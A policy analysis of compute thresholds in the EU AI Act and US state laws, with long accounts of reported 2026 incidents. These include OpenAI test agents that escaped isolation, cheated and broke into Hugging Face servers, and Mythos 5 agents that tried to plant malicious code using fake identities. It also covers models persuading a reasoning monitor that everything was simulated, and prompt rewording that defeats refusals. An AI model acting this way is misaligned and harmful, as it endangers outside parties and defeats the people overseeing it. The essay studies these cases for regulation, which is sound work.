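FLOP stands for floating-point operations. This model is below the EU's limit of 10^25. The larger Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

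That is nearly four times the limit.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. The research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to training on about 36 trillion tokens. Counting all 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model well above the limit.

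Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware they use. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include both methods. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 60 days, each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, and the training program achieves 40% of that speed. The total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission considers training compute "straightforward for providers to estimate", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Outsiders have a much harder time estimating it, because many companies publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, but it rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also used that much.

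When a company publishes too little about a model, Epoch often infers the training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimates for Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B were both above 10^25 FLOP, although both models are below it. Outsiders could therefore catch a developer that understated its compute tenfold, but they often can't tell whether a borderline model is over the limit.

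### What happens at 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the limit, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so many should know before training ends that their model will reach the limit. The notification includes the estimated compute and how the provider calculated it.

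A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk has to prove that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. Unless the provider persuades the Commission, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

It is unclear which characteristics would be enough. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that capability alone should not be decisive, since a very capable model might have near-perfect safeguards. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but the Commission should be wary of exempting models because of their safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from downloadable models for a few hundred dollars or less.

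When the Commission considers designating a model below the limit, it can look at more than size, training data and autonomy. Prighter's *Annex XIII* also lists the kinds of input and output, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* mentions the number of users and the tools the model can use. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a way to measure a model's "reach", because some harms, such as those from biased answers, grow with the number of people affected even if the model is not especially capable. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

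ESM3, a protein model, is one candidate for designation. Its developer trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the limit. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the law would allow the Commission to designate it anyway. Epoch's search found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP, so at that date the automatic limit would have missed any dangerous biology models that existed. Designation can correct such false negatives, but only after someone at the Commission or on its scientific panel has noticed the model.

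### Why regulators start with compute

Compute has practical advantages over most criteria that regulators have used in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, notes that fairly authoritative ways to measure it exist, that developers can estimate it before building a model, and that the companies running the computers may be able to verify it. Unlike a declared purpose, compute does not depend on how the developer describes the model. Thousands of chips running for weeks are also hard to hide from the owner of the data centre.

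A compute limit also spares small developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates that the training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At that cost per FLOP, a model just over the EU limit would have cost roughly $10 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same argument for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which only a few companies could reach, and only once or twice a year. The limit would rise over time to keep affecting only a few models.

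A compute limit will also flag a very large model whose most dangerous ability nobody anticipated, whereas capability tests can find only what the testers look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a system for pausing AI development, therefore prefers a compute limit to test results as the main trigger. It argues that advanced AI, unlike aviation, has no long record of failures from which to calculate the risk.

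Screening models by training compute depends on compute being a good guide to capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score better on tests. The relationship is strongest among models built at about the same time with similar methods, and weaker across different years and companies.

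### Capable models below the limit

Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. On this scale, the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161. The table shows some models whose training compute Epoch has also estimated. The first four are above the EU limit and the last three are below it.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
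|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 |

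DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 both scored higher than three of the four models above the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost equalled GPT-5's score less than nine months after GPT-5, with about a seventh of the compute. If GPT-5 was capable enough to deserve the Act's closer scrutiny, these models probably were too, and the automatic limit missed them. Anyone can download them, so their developers can't withdraw them.

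The figures are rough. Epoch calls its compute estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the limit that a 4% error would put it on the other side. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the order of the top few models could easily be different. The scores also measure general ability, so a model could be better or worse at hacking than its score suggests.

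The table also leaves out the most capable models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, because Epoch has no compute estimates for them. Their training probably used well over 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore seems to catch the first models to reach a new level of capability but miss those that reach it some months later with less compute.

More efficient training is one reason for this. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. If the ability first appears in a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could reproduce it two years later with 9.5 × 10^24, just under the limit. A fixed limit will miss more models with that ability each year, even if no developer tries to stay under it.

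A second reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the developer of a model like Llama 3 70B trained it further on a trillion tokens generated by a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Generating the tokens would take about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, and the extra training would take about 0.4 × 10^24. With the original 6.3 × 10^24, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the limit unless regulators also counted the compute used to train the larger model.

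Small models can score almost as high as large ones. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o4-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, given its small size, and the larger o3 probably with more. The scores were 146.5 for o4-mini and 147.1 for o3. Companies seldom explain exactly how they trained their small models, so it is hard to say how much distillation contributes to such scores. Meyers and colleagues write that distillation, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and specialised small models may quickly make compute a poor proxy for risk.

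Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers, for example by having it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem and choose the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the compute limits in the EU, the UK and a revoked US executive order, and found that none of them counts this compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the effect on Epoch's scores looks much smaller. OpenAI's Pro models, which use more compute for each answer, scored between 0.5 and 2.7 points higher than the standard versions. But the standard versions already reason at length, so the comparison leaves out most of the gain.

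The shift towards such methods helps explain why training runs have not grown as fast as people expected. Earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch estimates that it used about a fifteenth of that. OpenAI had released a larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

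Screening by training compute can also miss cheap modifications that make a model more dangerous. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This rule sensibly spares the many companies that make small adjustments, but someone who removes a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars makes it much more dangerous with a tiny fraction of that compute.

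### Weaker models above the limit

A fixed limit also flags more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2. Only GPT-4o is above the limit, although its late-2024 version scored 17 points lower. Under the Act's definition, a model this far behind no longer matches the most advanced ones. But its provider must make that case to the Commission, and the Act describes such exemptions as exceptional.

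Other models may be above the limit without being dangerous in the ways that most concern the Commission. Epoch's 2025 list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. They might help people deceive others but are unlikely to help anyone break into a computer. They also may not count as general-purpose models.

The number of models above the limit is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They extrapolated the growth in compute and how developers had divided it among models of different sizes.

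| Limit | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The AI Office could supervise fewer or more models than these figures suggest. Some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and some may not be general-purpose, but companies that modify models could add to the total. In May 2025, Epoch separately forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Both forecasts assume that training runs keep growing as they had before, but GPT-5's training run did not follow that trend.

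Even so, a few dozen more models would matter to an office with 36 people to evaluate them. If they divided a year's work equally among 165 models, each model would get about 350 hours. The older models would need much less than that, but the office would first need a second screen, in addition to the compute limit, to decide which ones it could safely ignore.

### Calls to change the limit

France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the limit, mainly to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to reconsider whether to use compute limits at all.

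The Commission can change the limit without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so "when necessary" for the limit to reflect the state of the art (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief national governments that September, and it preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. By April 2026, tens more models were expected to pass the limit within months, but the Commission had still not committed to an update. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes this as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market. The limit was still 10^25 FLOP in September 2026.

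Raising the limit to 10^26 would remove many false positives but add false negatives. Of the seven models in the table above, only Grok 4 would remain above the limit. GPT-5, which had the highest score, would fall below it.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Setting it at a tenth of that run's compute would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a plausible range of 6 to 35, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it. But if Grok 4 were the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 would be just above it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be well below it, with about a fifth of the compute needed.

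Whether the limit should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If regulators mainly want to see new capabilities when they first appear, it should rise with the largest training runs. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, it should fall, because reproducing that ability takes less compute each year. The Act's definition favours a rising limit because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, but a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer once a better one comes out.

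Most researchers who have studied the problem would keep compute as a first filter but supplement it. Ansari thinks compute is useful for identifying models that may be highly capable but doesn't reflect what happens after training. Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, is more sceptical. She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Toh and Jain would let a model's compute move it into a stricter tier but never into a more lenient one, so a small model with dangerous test results would still get close attention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using tests to adjust the compute limit, so regulators would lower it if models just below it began to show a dangerous ability. This seems the best way to keep a simple rule accurate, but it requires someone to test a sample of the models below the limit,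 and the automatic rule gives nobody a reason to do so.

### Compute and company size in California and New York

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that compute "should not be used alone", partly because compute does not measure how widely people use a model. Three months later, in September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which combines compute with the developer's size. New York's RAISE Act does much the same.

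| Law | Compute limit | Developer's size | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Not part of the limit | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue | January 2027 |

SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training. All developers with a model above the limit must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

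The New York legislature passed a somewhat different bill in June 2025. It measured a developer's size by its spending on computing for its largest models, with a threshold of $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of those models if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which directly addressed one of the weaknesses of a compute limit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

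Revenue is a weaker guide to danger than compute, though it is easy to check, and a company with $500 million a year can afford to write a safety framework. A new company that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold very little could train the most capable model in the world and still count as small. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its reporting duties to small developers too, if their models are trained with more than 10^26 operations.

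That higher limit is the larger weakness. On Epoch's estimate, GPT-5 would have been below it. OpenAI would still have to follow SB 53 if any of its other models passed the limit, and its safety framework would probably influence how it treated the rest. But SB 53 requires a report before release only for models above the limit, so a company could release a highly capable model below it without publishing one. A developer that had trained only efficient models like DeepSeek's would have no duties under the law.

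California's SB 53 does at least require the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions and recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, although only the legislature can adopt them.

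## Frontier models in 2026: how far the danger depended on context

The case for screening models by training compute, rather than by use, rests on the assumption that a model's dangerous capabilities carry over to every product built on it. For example, a recipe helper built on a model that can break into computers would inherit that ability. Three episodes in 2026 involving the most advanced models, often called frontier models, suggest that this assumption is mostly right about capability. But harm also requires opportunity, which depends on the setting: who can use the model, what tools and internet access it has, which safeguards are switched on and how closely people supervise it.

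### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, mainly technology and security companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company would not release the model to the public until it had safeguards to control the model's most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic was worried about the model's skill at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something the software's owner does not allow.

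Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the model's hacking skill to general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, which also make a model a good programmer or office assistant. This supports the view that a dangerous capability can appear whatever the developer intends, although it rests on Anthropic's own account of the training.

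A list of uses would not have flagged the model, because it had no specific purpose during training and the one Anthropic then gave it, helping companies find and repair flaws in their own software, is a good one. A compute limit would probably have caught it, along with dozens of less capable models. Only a test of its hacking skill could have singled it out.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Outside evidence largely supports this concern. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5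 about 3 months ahead.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of newly recorded serious flaws rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may simply have searched harder. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

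Epoch also found that some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. A regulator that tested only the unfinished version would have missed most of the improvement. FAA engineers had a similar problem when they worked from documents describing a weaker version of the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

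Test results also depend on the tools and targets that testers choose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when explicitly directed to do so and given network access. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. The harm it could do therefore depended partly on how well its targets were protected.

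The restriction changed who could use the capability. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the other partners used it to repair systems, while a criminal could have used it to attack systems not yet repaired. But there were more than 40 partners, and each added a place where someone might misuse the model or steal access to it.

### The June release

On 9 June Anthropic released two models of the same class. It offered Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, by invitation only, and made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Fable 5 had built-in safety classifiers, programs that check for dangerous requests, and that Mythos 5 did not. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

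Two months after deciding that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, Anthropic was selling a similar model to the public. The two decisions may be consistent, since the company had said it was waiting for safeguards. A screen based only on capability would have treated the two June models alike, although an ordinary Fable 5 user had much less opportunity to misuse its capabilities.

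How much a classifier reduces the danger depends on how persistent the user is. If it stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting through, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The company therefore also needs to notice repeated attempts and close the account, which it can do only while the model runs on computers it controls or can monitor.

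### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models write exploits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a research model used only inside the company drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship, also took part.

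OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another anyway. About 700 joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) describes how the attack grew out of efforts to cheat on the test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report, but none of this improved their scores.

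A list of uses would have missed the danger, because there was no product and the declared purpose was safety testing. OpenAI was already running a model-level screen, using ExploitGym to find out what its models could do. Testers usually switch off safeguards for this, because a filter would hide the ability they want to measure. The screening therefore put a highly capable model in a setting with unusually few restrictions. Pathogen researchers face a similar problem when they make a virus more dangerous to learn how it might evolve.

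The test itself seems to have made matters worse. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and some turned to increasingly risky methods.

Better supervision could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. The agents then caused an outage in early July. The managers handling the outage had not understood the significance of the messages. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and three days later the agents began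 using stolen access to Hugging Face.

OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. These warnings resemble the one about Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses, which was correct but did not change what the bank's examiners did.

OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the agents were more dangerous in a restricted laboratory than they would have been in those products. But OpenAI had designed the laboratory to keep the agents off the internet, and they reached it anyway. A sufficiently capable agent can gain access that its developer did not intend, so a regulator cannot assume that a model will operate only in the setting the developer describes.

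### The British test

That same month, AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on so agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. As AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains, both choices were common in such tests because they show the most a model can do.

Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents took actions against real people and organisations.

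| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

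The table probably overstates how precisely the test measured each model, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Chance would be unlikely to produce that difference in independent runs, but it is harder to rule out here.

As at OpenAI, the declared use was safety testing, so a list of uses would have flagged nothing. A test of hacking skill would have flagged Mythos 5, as Anthropic's own tests already had. AISI should have responded to that flag by tightening the conditions of its experiment. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),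 AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

AISI also had no live monitoring designed for the test. Its general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. That mistake only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

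### Why capability was not enough

A third factor, besides capability and opportunity, is how readily a model takes harmful actions when it has the chance. This depends on training and need not rise with capability. In a separate analysis of its hacking tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not clearly try more or less often.

Anthropic (2026) tested its own models in a simulated exercise that could not be solved without attacking outsiders. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their real-world rates could be quite different.

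But a model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak reassurance. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed versions of the British test. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other developers.

A model carries this tendency from one setting to another, just as it carries a capability, but testers may not see it until they happen to create the right conditions. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had warned in February that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous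 capabilities could go undetected before release. A model-level screen can therefore produce false negatives even when it measures hacking skill well.

The best evidence that the setting mattered comes from four further incidents at Anthropic, the earliest in January 2026. Models that should have been working offline had internet access because of an outside partner's error, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic searched records of about 481 million model runs and found no other cases as serious. It believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also tested the classifiers from Fable 5 and found they would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

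Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in showing that their public products are safe, and both judged their safeguards after learning what had gone wrong. However, Anthropic also reported that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

The agents at OpenAI gained internet access by escaping, those at Anthropic were given it by mistake, and those at AISI were given it on purpose. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the cases shared a lack of monitoring. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

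The danger depended on a model's access, tools, safeguards and supervision, not on the kind of context that the EU's list of high-risk uses describes. Any sensible list would approve uses such as repairing software and testing for safety, but a developer can change any of those four conditions without changing the declared use. These controls are also much less reassuring when they are easy to remove.

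### Downloadable models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer can no longer choose the users, monitor what they do or keep filters on, and users can cheaply remove the model's safety training. The model is still as capable, but the developer has lost most of its control over opportunities to misuse it.

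Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective for downloadable protein models and did not remove too much else. But the protection might not survive fine-tuning.

Downloadable models are not far behind closed ones. On Epoch AI's scale of general ability, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost equalled GPT-5 less than nine months after GPT-5 came out. The lag in hacking ability could be longer or shorter.

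If the lag for downloadable models were also about nine months in hacking, one could match Mythos Preview's skill in early 2027. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, so matching it may take longer. In August, OpenAI expected that many models from other developers, including open ones, would soon be comparable in capability to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Restricting a closed model therefore gives only temporary protection. A delay of several months is still useful if software companies use it to fix their most serious flaws, which was the purpose of Anthropic's partner programme. Attackers who download a model also need computing power and some skill, and they must get past their targets' defences. But nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, so any test has to come before release. It should also assess the model without its safeguards, because some users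 will remove them.

### Models that nobody has released

AI laws deal mainly with products that companies sell or offer to others, but the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. AISI concluded from the July incidents that harm can come from capable agents used in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

The EU AI Act barely covers such a prototype. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Under Recital 97, the duties also should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exclusion spares ordinary research the paperwork, but it also exempts the period when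 a new model may have the fewest safeguards.

The gap is narrower for a model that the developer plans to sell, because a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has to run tests at set points during development. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, it also had a duty to report serious incidents involving the model. But the Act defines such incidents mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether the break-in qualified.

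Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. As 高 reports, he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office could not have compelled OpenAI to answer questions when it published the post on 21 July, because the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Even then, those powers would have been of limited use, because the Act does not cover the prototype.

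California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. But the law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer deploys it, and sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

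It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, so lawyers could disagree about whether it was such a test. The prototype may also have been below the law's compute threshold, since OpenAI described it only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. New York's similar law was not yet in force.

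Britain's AISI tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, as the technology news site CTech notes. It could examine Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their filters off because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed. A developer that wanted to keep a prototype private could choose not to submit it.

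## Screening by use, by model or by developer: the arguments

Some people want regulators to screen AI by its use, some by what a model can do, and others by which company develops it. All three groups can find support in the events of July 2026, when AI agents attacked outsiders. The agents were highly capable and poorly supervised, and one of the models behind them was never meant for sale.

### The case for sorting by use

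The same model may write children's stories that are unsuitable for children, draft contracts that invent facts or reveal a client's secrets, and write software that is open to attack. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that a rule written for the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky. The uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, so the rule ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

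Single-purpose systems are also easier to test. Software that predicts whether borrowers will repay has a clear task, so a tester can check its predictions against actual repayments, limit the test to the kind of applications the lender receives, and expect another tester to get the same result. Because a general-purpose model has no such task, testers give it sets of questions that often bear little resemblance to the work people use it for. The results can change when a company fine-tunes the model or words its instructions differently. These tests also leave out the people and procedures around the model, which may catch its mistakes or make them worse.

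Even trivial changes in wording can affect a model's safety score. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests, such as how to smuggle drugs, each with 20 variations of the surrounding instructions that did not change what was asked. Another model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings, and for one by as much as 20%. Sometimes a few capital letters were enough to make a model answer a request it had refused.

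Stanovsky and colleagues contrast language models with cars. Engineers understand the physics of crashes, so a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that "benchmark performance is a poor proxy for real-world performance". They would sort applications into two tiers, with human oversight for uses such as medical diagnosis and clear warnings for uses such as summarising text.

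Their experiment is good evidence against certifying a model as safe because it refused a list of requests. It is weaker evidence against capability tests, because it measured whether models refused to help, not what they could do. The models were also fairly small, at 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Sorting by use also has the advantage of leaving each danger to people who understand it. Copyright lawyers and officials who try to stop the spread of weapons use different methods and tolerate different amounts of risk. Wang and colleagues fear that a single law for all AI would fail to account for these differences.

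Wang and colleagues also warn that regulating a technique encourages companies to switch to another. When the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, a method of splicing genes, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that change genes at random. Wang and colleagues think the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the restricted ones.

### Misuse that nobody declares

Someone planning a cyberattack will not declare it, so regulators cannot identify it from a list of uses. Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators look beyond AI to everything else an attacker needs. A person who wants to make a biological weapon has to turn an idea into a genetic sequence, turn the sequence into a living organism, and then grow, test and release it. Several of these steps take materials, equipment and skills that few people have. Governments can license laboratories and check orders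 for dangerous materials, whichever model the person consulted.

This argument is persuasive for biology as long as the obstacles remain. The researchers acknowledge that AI could weaken those obstacles, for instance by finding a way to make a weapon from ingredients that nobody controls. The approach is much less useful against hacking, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

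Rules on use also reach the wrong people when the fault is in the model. Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, make this point in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argue that training can give a model dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, that its users can seldom detect. If an AI system might defraud the company using it, regulating that company makes little sense. An attacker who uses a single weakness to hijack a widely used model could also cause failures in businesses across the economy, including many whose use of it looks harmless.

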